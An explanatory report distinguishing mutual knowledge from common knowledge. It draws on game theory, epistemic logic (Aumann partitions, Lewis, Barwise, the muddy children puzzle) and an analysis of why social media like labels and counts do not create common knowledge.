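# Common knowledge and mutual knowledge: how they differ, and why "Fred liked this" does not give people common knowledge

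## What is the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge?

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists worked out the distinction to explain how people act together, and linguists, computer scientists and psychologists have since taken it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Hume was perhaps the first to argue, in 1740, that people who coordinate must all know what behaviour to expect of one another. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis in his book *Convention* (1969), building on work by the economist Thomas Schelling.

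Ann and Bob each see a post about a meeting in their social media feeds, labeled "Fred liked this", but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Fred's like is mutual knowledge between them, because both know about it. It is not common knowledge, because neither knows that the other knows. If each wants to go to the meeting only with the other, this lack of common knowledge can keep both of them at home.

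### Orders of knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the step from mutual to common knowledge with a class of students. Each arrives knowing that Peter, their instructor, will be late, but may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody learns anything new about Peter. But everyone hears the remark and can see the others hearing it, so each student now knows that the rest know, knows that the rest know this too, and so on without limit.

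There are many intermediate conditions between the silent class and the talking one, and theorists number them. A fact is mutual knowledge of order n if you can truthfully put "everyone knows that" in front of it n times. Order 1 is ordinary mutual knowledge, order 2 means everyone knows that everyone knows the fact, and common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. Each order implies the lower ones, because people can only know what is true. If everyone knows that everyone knows a fact, then everyone does know it. A lower order doesn't guarantee a higher one, though. Ann and Bob lack order 2 because neither knows that the other has seen the label.

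The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, uses a set of cases from Dan Greco that illustrate these orders one at a time. A professor offers every student $10 if, without communicating, they all write down the same US state, which must not be the state they are in. She tells the whole room that she grew up in Maine and that it is lovely in the fall, which makes Maine the obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student separately and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know where she grew up (order 1), but none has any reason to expect the others to write "Maine". If she whispers to each student that she is privately telling everybody, but that this student is the only one who knows she is doing so, they all know that they all know (order 2), but each student thinks the others believe nobody else was told. A longer whisper of the same kind gives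 order 3, and the pattern can be continued to any higher order.

Lederman doubts that these cases prove as much as they seem to. By the fourth or fifth whisper, the sentences are so complicated that some students will not understand them, and those who do may well doubt that the others have. The students may then never reach the order that the professor intends, and that failure, rather than the lack of an endless list, could explain the feeling that something is missing. This objection does not apply to the early whispers, which anyone can follow, and they are enough to show that order 1 falls well short of a public announcement.

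### The meeting game

Often it does not matter whether something everyone knows is also common knowledge. A commuter who knows that it will rain takes an umbrella, whatever other commuters know. Other people's knowledge matters when each person's best choice depends on others making the matching choice, which game theorists call a coordination game. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives the example of a march that millions of people would each like to join, provided that a million others do. They may all march or all stay at home, and in both cases everyone's expectations turn out to be right.

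Outcomes like these are equilibria, meaning sets of choices, one for each person, from which no one gains by changing only their own. For example, Ann and Bob must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to go to the meeting or stay at home. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both go, 0 for going alone, and 3 for staying at home whatever the other does. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

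| | Bob goes | Bob stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann stays** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both go, either would drop from 4 to 3 by staying home instead, so neither has a reason to switch. If both stay, either would drop from 3 to 0 by going alone, so again neither has a reason to switch. If only one goes, that person gets 0 and would rather have stayed. So there are two equilibria, not counting any in which Ann and Bob choose at random, and both prefer the one where they both go. Game theorists call this pattern the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag together or catch something smaller apart.

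Going is worth it for Ann if she thinks the probability that Bob will go is at least 3/4. Going gives her 4 if he goes and 0 otherwise, so if she thinks he will go with probability p, she expects 4p from going. Staying gives her 3 for certain. A person who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, expects only 2 from going and stays at home. Two such people end up with 3 each when they could have had 4, though neither has made a mistake.

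Learning that Bob has seen the post would help Ann only up to a point, because Bob faces the same decision. He will go only if he thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that she will, so Ann has to consider what Bob expects her to do, and then what he thinks she expects him to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress for a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should try the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. He can be that confident only if he thinks she is confident enough that he will go there, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would solve their problem, but common knowledge that the store has a second floor would not. Similarly, common knowledge that a meeting is taking place would not be enough for Ann and Bob, who must also expect each other to act on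 it.

None of this carries over to the prisoner's dilemma, which is named for two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. The meeting becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs change. Suppose the meeting would win a benefit that people who stay at home also receive. Going is now worth 3 if both go and 0 alone, while staying is worth 4 if the other goes and 1 if nobody does. If Bob goes with probability p, Ann expects 3p from going and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from staying. Staying is better by exactly 1 at every value of p, so Ann would be just as tempted to stay if she knew what Bob would do. In a 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that a hunter who promises to come for the stag has no reason to go back on it once he knows the other has heard, whereas a suspect's promise to keep quiet is not credible.

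Chwe (2001) points out in *Rational Ritual* that groups often punish free riders, and that people usually want to join in the punishing only if others do. Punishing free riders is therefore usually a coordination game itself.

### A plan that fails three times

Chwe illustrates why the orders matter with a bus ride. Two colleagues who travel home together, here called Ann and Bob, have been separated on a packed bus, with Ann near the front door and Bob near the back. Before their usual stop, a mutual friend shouts from the pavement, inviting them for a drink. Each would enjoy the drink but cares mainly about the other's company. The doors open, and each has to decide alone whether to get off.

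Perhaps Ann is asleep and hears nothing. The invitation is then not even mutual knowledge, and the plan fails at order 1.

Perhaps Ann does hear, but Bob looks for her through the crowd and cannot find her. Both of them know about the invitation, but the plan fails at order 2 because Bob does not know that Ann knows, so he stays on the bus.

Or Bob sees Ann raise her head and look round for him, but cannot tell whether she has spotted him. He knows that she heard the shout. But if she has not spotted him, she does not know whether he heard it and will stay on, so Bob stays on too. Suppose that Ann did in fact spot him and could see that he had heard. Each of them then knows that the other knows, which is order 2, but they still miss the drink because of a failure at order 3: Bob does not know that Ann knows that he knows.

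Chwe concludes that every level is necessary. That is right for people who will move only when they are certain, but too strong for people who will act on good odds. In the meeting game, suppose getting off together is worth 4, getting off alone 0 and staying on 3. Bob can then get off despite some doubt about whether Ann spotted him, as long as he puts the chance that she gets off at 3/4 or more. Still, the three failures show that a doubt about what the other person knows can ruin a plan as thoroughly as not having heard the invitation, even when that doubt is several levels up.

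Eye contact removes all these doubts at once. If Ann and Bob are looking at each other when the shout comes, Bob sees that Ann has heard it and that she sees he has heard it too, so he never has to work through the steps. They could still both let the doors close, since staying on together remains an equilibrium. Chwe's appendix on two people who face each other likewise has an "unsuccessful" equilibrium as well as a "successful" one. But if colleagues like each other's company, a glance will nearly always be enough for them to get off together.

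How much people need to know about each other's knowledge depends on what they want. Suppose instead that the person on the pavement is Ann's boyfriend, and that Ann would rather join him than stay with Bob. She gets off whatever Bob does. Bob cares only about Ann's company, so he needs to know that she heard the shout, but he doesn't need her to know that he heard it. One step of knowledge about another person's knowledge is enough in this case.

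### A clash of terms

Other writers use these terms with different and sometimes opposite meanings, and "mutual knowledge" causes the most confusion. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer used it in 1972 for the full endless hierarchy, which Lewis had called common knowledge. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), an influential paper on how listeners work out what speakers are referring to, followed Schiffer because they found his term "more transparent and less open to misinterpretation". They called the finite levels "shared" knowledge, with a number attached. Pinker told Mounk that he still thinks "mutual knowledge" would have been the better name for the hierarchy, and that he used it in an earlier book but gave it up because the experts had settled on "common knowledge".

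Linguists have never quite settled on terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) describes a "terminological free-for-all" and reserves "mutual" for what is fully in the open between speakers. Some of the linguists and philosophers it discusses count a belief as mutual once it goes three levels deep, while others require infinitely many levels.

Experimental papers mostly use "common knowledge" in Lewis's sense, but they have their own names for the levels below it. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, call mutual knowledge of order n "shared knowledge to depth n", and call a fact "private knowledge" if at least one person in the group knows it. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, use "private knowledge" for a fact that each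 person knows without knowing that the others do. In their example, the residents of a block of flats all see the same act of vandalism in the courtyard through cracks in their drapes. A game theorist would call that mutual knowledge of order 1. Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, call news "private" if each partner gets it separately, "shared" if a messenger conveys it to both, and "common" if it comes over a loudspeaker.

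The term "common knowledge" can be misleading because of its everyday meaning. When people say it is common knowledge that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, they mean only that most educated people know it. Lewis also came to think the term unfortunate, because his definition rested on what people have reason to believe and gave "no assurance that it will be knowledge, or even that it will be true".

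This report uses these terms as game theorists do. Mutual knowledge means that everyone in the group knows a fact. It doesn't imply that anyone knows what the others know. In mutual knowledge of order 2, everyone also knows that everyone knows the fact, and each higher order adds another such layer. Common knowledge includes every layer. Ann and Bob, who each see the label alone on a screen, have mutual knowledge of order 1 that Fred liked the post.

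## How can an endless list be defined exactly?

One failed level is enough to show that Ann and Bob lack common knowledge of Fred's like, and order 2 fails. Showing that people have common knowledge is harder, because nobody can check an endless list one level at a time. Between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, several writers, working largely independently, found ways to define the whole list at once. They wanted the idea for different purposes.

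### Who worked it out, and why

Hume and Schelling did not formally define common knowledge. Lewis wanted to explain conventions, such as driving on one side of the road or using a word with a certain meaning. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, he set out to analyse convention along Hume's lines, starting from Schelling's coordination games.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to Liz and Robert in the department store to explain why Lewis needed the higher levels. Suppose both go to the second floor, each believing that the other goes there out of mindless habit. They meet, but Lewis would not call this a convention, because each is wrong about the other. Or suppose each knows the other is thinking, but Liz wrongly believes that Robert sees her as acting out of habit. The mistake is then one level higher. Lewis required common knowledge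 to exclude such mistakes at every level.

The sociologist Morris Friedell published a definition slightly earlier. In *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), he studied sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks…", which come up in games and in the sociology of knowledge, and defined a complete consensus that he called "common opinion". The article came out in January 1969 and grew out of a 1967 technical report, as van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009) point out in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*. They note that economists usually credit Robert Aumann with the first formal analysis and philosophers credit Lewis, and they use this to illustrate that common beliefs can be false. They also quote Friedell's principle that anyone who sees another person looking at them is also seen looking back. Friedell combined this with some simpler assumptions to show that eye contact gives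 two people common knowledge that both are present.

Schiffer came to the idea in 1972 through the theory of meaning. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes Schiffer's example of two people dining with a conspicuous candle on the table between them. Each faces the candle and the other person, who is facing the candle and the first person, and so on. The economist Aumann published his version in 1976 to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

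### States, partitions and knowledge

Aumann's version is the easiest to calculate with. It begins with a list of states, each a complete way things might be. An event is the set of states in which some fact holds.

Suppose Ann and Bob can reach their meeting only by a riverside path. The river stands at one of five levels, and these are the five states. The path is dry at levels 1 to 4 and under water at level 5, so the event "the path is dry" is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. Ann and Bob each look at an inexact gauge. Ann's shows "1 or 2", "3 or 4" or "5". Bob's shows "1", "2 or 3" or "4 or 5". Each understands how both gauges work but sees only their own.

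A gauge sorts the states into groups, and the person using it cannot tell apart states in the same group. Each group is called a cell, and the cells together are the person's partition.

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| **Ann** | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} |
| **Bob** | {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} |

A person knows an event if it holds at every state in their cell. At level 3, Ann's cell is {3, 4}. The path is dry at both levels, so she knows it is dry. At level 4, Bob's cell is {4, 5}. The path is dry at level 4 but not at level 5, so he does not know it is dry.

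The states at which Ann knows something form a set, so her knowing it is also an event, which Bob may or may not know. If E is the event that the path is dry, then K(E) is the event that everyone knows E, the set of states at which Ann and Bob both know it. K(E) is mutual knowledge of order 1. Order 2 is K(K(E)), the event that everyone knows that everyone knows E, and each further order applies K once more. Common knowledge of E is the intersection of all these events, the set of states that belong to every one of them.

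Modeling knowledge with partitions requires strong assumptions about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions on knowledge that together amount to having a partition. Three of them are that people know only what is true, that they know what they know, and that whenever they don't know something, they know that they don't. The last is doubtful for real people, because someone who has never thought of a possibility is unaware of not knowing about it. Without that condition, the sets of states that a person considers possible may overlap instead of forming separate cells.

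### The five levels worked through

To find each order, take the event from the row above and ask at which levels Ann knows it and at which Bob does.

| Order | Event to know | Ann knows it at | Bob knows it at | Both know it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | {1, 2} |
| 3 | {1, 2} | 1, 2 | 1 | {1} |
| 4 | {1} | none | 1 | none |

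When the river is at level 1, the fact that the path is dry is mutual knowledge of order 3 but not of order 4, so it is not common knowledge. It is not common knowledge at any other river level either, because at each one mutual knowledge of it fails at some order.

At level 1, Bob knows the exact level and Ann knows that it is 2 at most, so neither is worried about a flood. But Ann has to allow for level 2, where Bob's gauge would show "2 or 3" and he would have to allow for 3. At level 3 Ann's would show "3 or 4", so she would have to allow for 4. At level 4 Bob's would show "4 or 5", so he would have to allow for a flood. Ann therefore cannot rule out that Bob cannot rule out that she cannot rule out that he cannot rule out a flooded path. Whether such a remote doubt should keep anyone at home depends on how probable it is.

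Van Ditmarsch and colleagues draw the same chain for a couple that must agree on who will collect the children from daycare. A fact is common knowledge for the couple if it holds at every state on the chain.

### Aumann's definition and public events

Aumann's definition collects these chains into one partition. One partition is coarser than another if you can get it by merging the other's cells. Aumann takes the finest partition that is coarser than everyone's, which mathematicians call the meet. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the cell of the meet that includes that state.

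You can find such a cell by starting from a state, adding every state that somebody cannot tell apart from it, and repeating this for each added state until no new ones turn up. In the river example, Ann's cell {1, 2} overlaps Bob's {2, 3}, which overlaps her {3, 4}, which overlaps his {4, 5}. The meet therefore has a single cell, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and Ann and Bob commonly know only that the river stands somewhere between 1 and 5.

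With a slightly better gauge that distinguishes 2 from 3, Bob has the cells {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}, and the chain breaks between 2 and 3. The meet now has two cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The path is dry throughout {1, 2}, so at levels 1 and 2 it is now common knowledge that the path is dry. If the river is at level 1, Ann's gauge still shows "1 or 2" and Bob's still shows "1", so neither has learned anything new about the water. But Ann cannot rule out level 2, where Bob's gauge would now show "2" instead of "2 or 3", so he would no longer have to allow for 3.

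Common knowledge can also be defined without the meet. A public event is one that cannot happen without everyone in the group knowing it. In symbols, F is public if F = K(F). With Bob's better gauge, "the level is 1 or 2" is a public event, because at either level both gauges rule out everything above 2. An event E is common knowledge at a state if some public event holds there and implies E.

### Why the definitions agree

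In a model with partitions, the endless list, Aumann's definition by the meet and the definition by public events always give the same answer. The proof shows that the public-event definition implies the list, the list implies Aumann's definition, and Aumann's definition implies the public-event definition.

A public event F is one that everyone knows whenever it happens. If F implies E, everyone also knows E whenever F happens, because any cell inside F is also inside E. So F implies K(E), the event that everyone knows E. The same argument with K(E) in place of E shows that F implies K(K(E)), and it can be repeated without limit. If F holds at the actual state, every order of mutual knowledge of E therefore holds there too.

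If every order holds at the actual state, the meet's cell around that state lies entirely inside E. If the cell contained a state outside E, a chain would lead there from the actual state, and at each link somebody could not tell the two neighbouring states apart. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* works backwards along this chain. At the last state before the end, somebody does not know E, so order 1 fails there. One state further back, somebody cannot rule out a state where order 1 fails, so order 2 fails. Repeating this step back to the actual state shows that some finite order fails there, which contradicts the assumption that every order holds.

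Finally, suppose the meet's whole cell lies inside E. That cell is made up of complete cells of Ann's partition and also of complete cells of Bob's, so whenever it happens, both know that it has happened. It is therefore a public event that implies E, which completes the circle of implications.

The proof also gives a quick way to find a fact's highest order of mutual knowledge. If the shortest chain from the actual state to a state where the fact is false has m links, that order is m − 1. The chain from level 1 to level 5 has four links, which gives order 3, as in the table. This rule also limits how far anyone has to check. In a model with five states, the shortest chain has at most four links, so a fact that is mutual knowledge of order 4 is already common knowledge.

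### What a finite mind has to do

These results answer the complaint that common knowledge would take an infinite mind, because people who can recognise a public event do not have to go through the levels one at a time. Vromen quotes two examples from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: a goat walks into a room, and all the lights in a room suddenly go out. In each case, everyone in the room immediately has common knowledge of the event without working anything out, though one can dispute whether everyday events are ever perfectly public.

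Lederman adds that having infinitely many beliefs is unremarkable. For every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times. All of these beliefs come from his single belief that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. He thinks it is harder to say which single belief would produce the endless list required for common knowledge.

One candidate is a belief about the whole situation. Lederman takes an example from the philosopher Jane Heal, in which two people are dining together when a loud quarrel starts at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. In a contrasting case, one diner drops a piece of potato and hopes the other hasn't seen. The other has, but politely pretends otherwise. Both diners know about the potato, but only the quarrel is out in the open. Lederman describes the quarrel as part of "the scene", which also includes the fact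 that both diners know the scene. It follows from the scene that both know of the quarrel, that both know this, and so on. Diners who reasoned perfectly would arrive at every level, but real diners only need to grasp the scene.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert dealt with human limits in 1989 by imagining a "smooth-reasoner" counterpart for each person, with unlimited time and memory, who thinks through every level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* reply that Aumann's and Lewis's earlier definitions didn't require people to reason through every level.

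### Barwise's three views

In 1988 the logician Jon Barwise compared three ways of understanding common knowledge. One is the endless list, and another is the shared situation, as in the restaurant scene. The third is a circular definition, in which a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare this with defining an endless stream of zeros as a zero followed by an endless stream of zeros. Although that definition refers to itself, exactly one stream fits it.

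In terms of states, the circular definition requires an event X that is the same as "everyone knows both E and X". Mathematicians call such an X a fixed point. With Bob's better gauge, {1, 2} is a fixed point, because 1 and 2 are exactly the levels at which Ann and Bob both know that the path is dry and the level is 1 or 2. The empty set is also a fixed point, since nobody ever knows something impossible, so Barwise took the largest fixed point.

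In models with partitions, all three views are equivalent, but Barwise argued that outside such models no two of them are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that the circular definition implies every level of the list and gave examples in which every level holds but the circular condition fails. In a partition model, somebody who knows each item on a list automatically knows the whole list, even if it is infinite. Without that assumption, people might know every finite level and still not know that all the levels hold. You could then add "everyone knows the whole list", and after that "everyone knows that everyone knows the whole list". The encyclopedia credits the game theorist Aviad Heifetz with showing that the circular definition implies all of these further levels, but that no collection of them implies the circular definition. Barwise thought that the circular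 definition was the best analysis of the concept, but that the shared situation was more useful for understanding how people use common knowledge.

### Lewis's reasons to believe

Lewis's definition, which Vromen quotes in full, is closest to the shared situation. He works with what people have reason to believe instead of what they know. A fact is common knowledge in a group, he proposes, if there is some state of affairs A that meets these conditions:

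1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates the fact to everyone.

A indicates X to you if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give you reason to believe X. Lewis calls A a basis for common knowledge.

For example, let A be a student's saying aloud in class that Peter will be late, with Ann and Bob both listening. Ann has reason to believe that the student said this, and the remark indicates that Peter will be late, so she has reason to believe that he will be. The remark also indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe the student made it. If she has reason to think that Bob draws the same conclusions from such remarks as she does, then she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that Peter will be late. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Ann can now expect Bob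 to have reasoned this far too, which gives her the next level, and this step can be repeated without end.

Common knowledge depends on people expecting each other to draw the same conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white gown and says, "I'm sorry. It was my fault." The guest already knew whose fault it was. From the apology she learns that the waiter knows it too, but only if he can rely on her to understand his words in the usual way and she can rely on him to mean them that way. Lewis therefore assumed that people have reason to believe they share inductive standards and background information.

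Lewis did not prove that this assumption is enough to get from one level to the next. Cubitt and Sugden (2003) set out to reconstruct his theory more formally in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, and Vromen explains how they closed the gap. They took "Ann has reason to believe something" to mean that it follows in a system of reasoning that she accepts, and they added two principles. If A indicates something to Ann, she has reason to believe that A indicates it to Bob too. And if A indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe A, and she has reason to believe that A indicates x to Bob, then A indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe x. Lewis's missing step follows from the two principles together.

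Vromen has two objections to this reconstruction. A consistent system of reasoning cannot give you reasons for opposite conclusions, yet people often have them. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which was a reason to think he wasn't. The reconstruction also gives everyone reason to believe every logical truth, however obscure. Vromen therefore allows people to have several reasons and combine them. For him, A indicates a fact to Ann if she has a reason to believe that A implies it. His proof needs only two small pieces of logic, not all logical truths. He also examines a version by the philosopher Giacomo Sillari that uses possible states, and finds that two of its principles contradict each other.

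Lewis's account differs from Aumann's in several ways. One is that it doesn't guarantee truth, as Lewis conceded. If the student who spoke up was mistaken about Peter, the class can meet all of Lewis's conditions for common knowledge of something false. That is impossible in Aumann's model, because people in it know only what is true.

Aumann and Lewis also differ in how the levels come about. In Aumann's model nobody reasons, because Ann's cell already settles everything she knows, including all the logical consequences. The model also assumes that everyone understands everyone else's partition, as Ann and Bob understand each other's gauges. Lewis explains how people could come to such an understanding. Suppose that a loudspeaker at the riverside announces in French that the path is dry, and Ann doubts whether Bob speaks French. Aumann could represent this by adding states in which Bob doesn't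 understand, and the announcement's meaning would then not be a public event. Lewis's account also explains why, since Ann has no reason to expect Bob to draw her conclusion from what they both heard. Cubitt and Sugden think that theorists overlooked some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's work because they took the concept of common knowledge from later, independent sources.

The accounts also differ in how they treat people's actual reasoning. Lewis described his levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". People turn their reasons into actual beliefs only for the first few levels, and each further level requires them to be more rational and more confident that others are rational. Cubitt and Sugden show that the members of a group would actually believe every level if they all reasoned faultlessly and the same basis A gave them common reason to believe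 that they all did, though they accept that real people are not like that.

### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows that common knowledge can help people find things out as well as act together, even when the announcement that creates it contains nothing new. The puzzle is much older than the theory of common knowledge. According to *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, from the University of Amsterdam's logic institute (ILLC), van Ditmarsch traced it to early 19th-century France. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has one about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces, and the children here have the diners' names.

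Cathy and Mark both have mud on their foreheads after playing outside. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them both, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks anyone who knows they are muddy to step forward, and he repeats the request until somebody does. The children do not talk, but both reason well, and each knows that the other does.

Nobody moves at the first request. Cathy sees that Mark is muddy, but she can't tell from this whether her own forehead is muddy too. If hers were clean, Mark would have seen no mud, concluded that he must be muddy, and stepped forward. He didn't, so she must be muddy. Mark reasons the same way, and they both step forward at the second request.

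Before their father spoke, both children knew that at least one of them was muddy, since each could see the other. But Cathy did not know that Mark knew it. As far as she could tell, her own forehead was clean, in which case Mark would see a clean forehead and might think that nobody was muddy. The announcement removed that possibility. Without it, she could not have learned anything from his standing still.

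Now Jennifer joins them, and all three are muddy. Each child may be clean or muddy, so there are eight possible states. Each public event rules out some of these states.

| | How many may be muddy | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 8 |
| After the announcement | 1, 2 or 3 | 7 |
| After nobody moves at the first request | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| After nobody moves at the second request | 3 | 1 |

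If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and step forward at the first request. When nobody does, the children can rule out the three states with one muddy child. If exactly two were muddy, each of them would see one muddy forehead and one clean one, realise that the muddy child they saw could not be the only one, and step forward at the second request. When nobody does, the children can also rule out the three states with two muddy children. Only the state with three muddy children remains, so all three step forward at the third request. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats each failure to step forward as another public announcement, in which the children say they do not know whether they are muddy.

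Each link of a chain can change only one forehead, because a child cannot tell apart two states that differ only in the child's own forehead. A chain therefore needs three links to get from three muddy children to none. So before the announcement, "at least one child is muddy" was mutual knowledge of order 2 but not of order 3. Cathy thought it possible that Jennifer thought it possible that Mark thought it possible that everybody was clean. With k muddy children, the fact is mutual knowledge of order k − 1, so even a hundred muddy children would not have common knowledge of it until their father announced it.

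Halpern and Moses note in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that if the father said nothing, the children would answer "no" for ever, however often he asked. In all eight states, no child can work out the state of their own forehead. They would all stand still whichever state was true, so their standing still would rule out none of the states. Whispering "at least one" to each child alone, with no hint that the others were hearing it too, would not help either. *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant* (2007) contains a computer-checkable solution that also starts from the father's statement. In it, common knowledge of "at least one" can grow into common knowledge of "at least two", but shared knowledge does not progress in this way.

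The puzzle also depends on the children's trust in one another and in their father. If Cathy thought that Mark might be daydreaming, she could not conclude anything from his failure to move. The father must also be reliably truthful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of diners who believe a cook when he announces, as a joke, that somebody is messy, though all of them are clean. Each would see only clean faces, so they would all wipe their own at once.

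## What does "Fred liked this" tell people, and what does it leave out?

Suppose Grace wrote the post about the meeting and Fred liked it. The platform can let people know about his like by notifying Grace, putting a label such as "Fred liked this" above the post in some of his friends' feeds, and showing how many likes the post has. The wording of the label varies, and on Facebook it now appears as a bubble on a video. Each display reaches a different set of people, but none gives them common knowledge of the like.

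### A notification, a label and a count

Fred knows that he tapped the button, and Grace knows it once she has looked at her notifications. His like is then mutual knowledge between them. Grace also knows that Fred knows, since he tapped the button. But Fred can't tell whether she has looked unless she gives some sign, such as a reply. Without one, he doesn't know that she knows, so order 2 fails.

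Sometimes even order 1 fails, because people don't always know what their accounts have liked. According to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024), an account linked to the US senator Ted Cruz liked a pornographic post in 2017, and Cruz blamed a staff member's mistake. If he was right, strangers may have known about the like before he did.

The "Fred liked this" label is for people other than the post's author. Even if Ann and Bob both see it, they still have only mutual knowledge of order 1. Fred doesn't know which of his friends have seen it, so he doesn't have mutual knowledge of order 2 with either of them.

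People learn less from a count. If Ann sees that 12 accounts liked the post, she doesn't learn whether Fred's was one of them. If Bob has seen the count too, they have mutual knowledge that somebody liked the post, but not that Fred did. The exception is a small group in which everybody has liked the post. In a private group of ten that includes Fred, any member who sees a count of ten knows that he liked the post, but not who else has looked since the count reached ten.

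| Display | Group | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Fred and Grace | Yes, once Grace has looked | No. Grace knows that Fred knows, but he doesn't know that she does | No. Grace knows that Fred can't tell |
| **Label** | Ann and Bob | Only if both saw it | No. Neither knows whether the other saw it | No |
| **Count** | Ann and Bob | No. Neither knows that Fred is among the likers | No | No |

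### What Facebook, Instagram and X display

Facebook's friend bubbles are the closest thing to the "Fred liked this" label in 2026. *Friend bubbles* (2026), an article by engineers at Facebook's owner, Meta, explains how they work on Facebook's short videos, called Reels. A bubble marks a video that a friend has liked or reacted to, and tapping it opens a private chat with that friend.

Meta does not show every friend's like. Its software first uses two models to estimate how close the viewer is to each friend. Meta trains one by asking randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life, and that model scores trillions of pairs of friends every week. The other learns from what people do when they see bubbles, such as liking, commenting or resharing. A friend's bubble appears only if the estimated closeness passes a threshold that Meta calls "conservative". So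 Ann may see Fred's bubble on a video while Bob sees the same video without it, because the software rates Bob and Fred as less close, and Ann cannot work out that rating.

Bob could still find out about Fred's like by looking it up. Android Authority's *How to hide likes on Facebook* (2025) explains that anyone who can see a Facebook post can also see who reacted to it. The post's author can hide the number of reactions. But Ann knows only that Bob could look, not that he has.

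The "Friends" tab in Instagram's Reels section contains reels that friends have liked, created, reposted or commented on, according to Meta's *User Control*. TechPP (2025) adds that the tab covers only people who follow each other, and mostly the ones a user interacts with most. Make Tech Easier's *How to Hide Likes & Comments in Instagram Reels Friends Tab* explains that Fred can also keep his likes out of the tab by switching a setting from "Followers you follow back", the default, to "No one". So if Ann doesn't see a like from Fred, she can't conclude that he didn't like the reel.

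On X, formerly Twitter, only a post's author can now see who liked it. Posts still appear to show how many likes they have, as Fortune (2024) reported when X made the change.

### The label in five states

Aumann's partitions can show exactly how close the label brings Ann and Bob to common knowledge. The following example is not from the literature, but it applies his definitions unchanged. Ann and Bob each count as having seen the label only if they noticed it.

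| State | Did Fred like the post? | Who saw the label? |
|---|---|---|
| **No like** | No | Nobody |
| **Unseen** | Yes | Nobody |
| **Ann only** | Yes | Ann |
| **Bob only** | Yes | Bob |
| **Both** | Yes | Ann and Bob |

Ann can observe only whether the label is on her own screen. Her partition therefore has two cells, {Ann only, both} if the label is there and {no like, unseen, Bob only} if it isn't. She can't tell apart the states within a cell. Bob's cells are {Bob only, both} and {no like, unseen, Ann only}.

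| Order | Event to know | Ann knows it at | Bob knows it at | Both know it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {unseen, Ann only, Bob only, both} | Ann only, both | Bob only, both | {both} |
| 2 | {both} | none | none | none |

Fred's like is mutual knowledge in only one of the five states, "both", in which Ann and Bob both saw the label. Even there it is not mutual knowledge of order 2, because Ann can't rule out the state "Ann only", and in that state Bob couldn't rule out that Fred never liked the post. The chain from "both" to "no like" has two links, so the like is mutual knowledge of order 1.

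An item's reach is the share of a group that the platform actually shows it to. In the state "both", the label has a reach of 100%, but order 2 still fails because Ann's screen looks the same whether the label reached both of them or only her. Order 2 also fails in larger groups. For ten friends there are 1,025 states, one in which Fred didn't like the post and 1,024 for the possible sets of friends who saw the label. The like is mutual knowledge among the ten in only one of these states, and even there order 2 fails, because no friend can rule out being the only one who saw the label.

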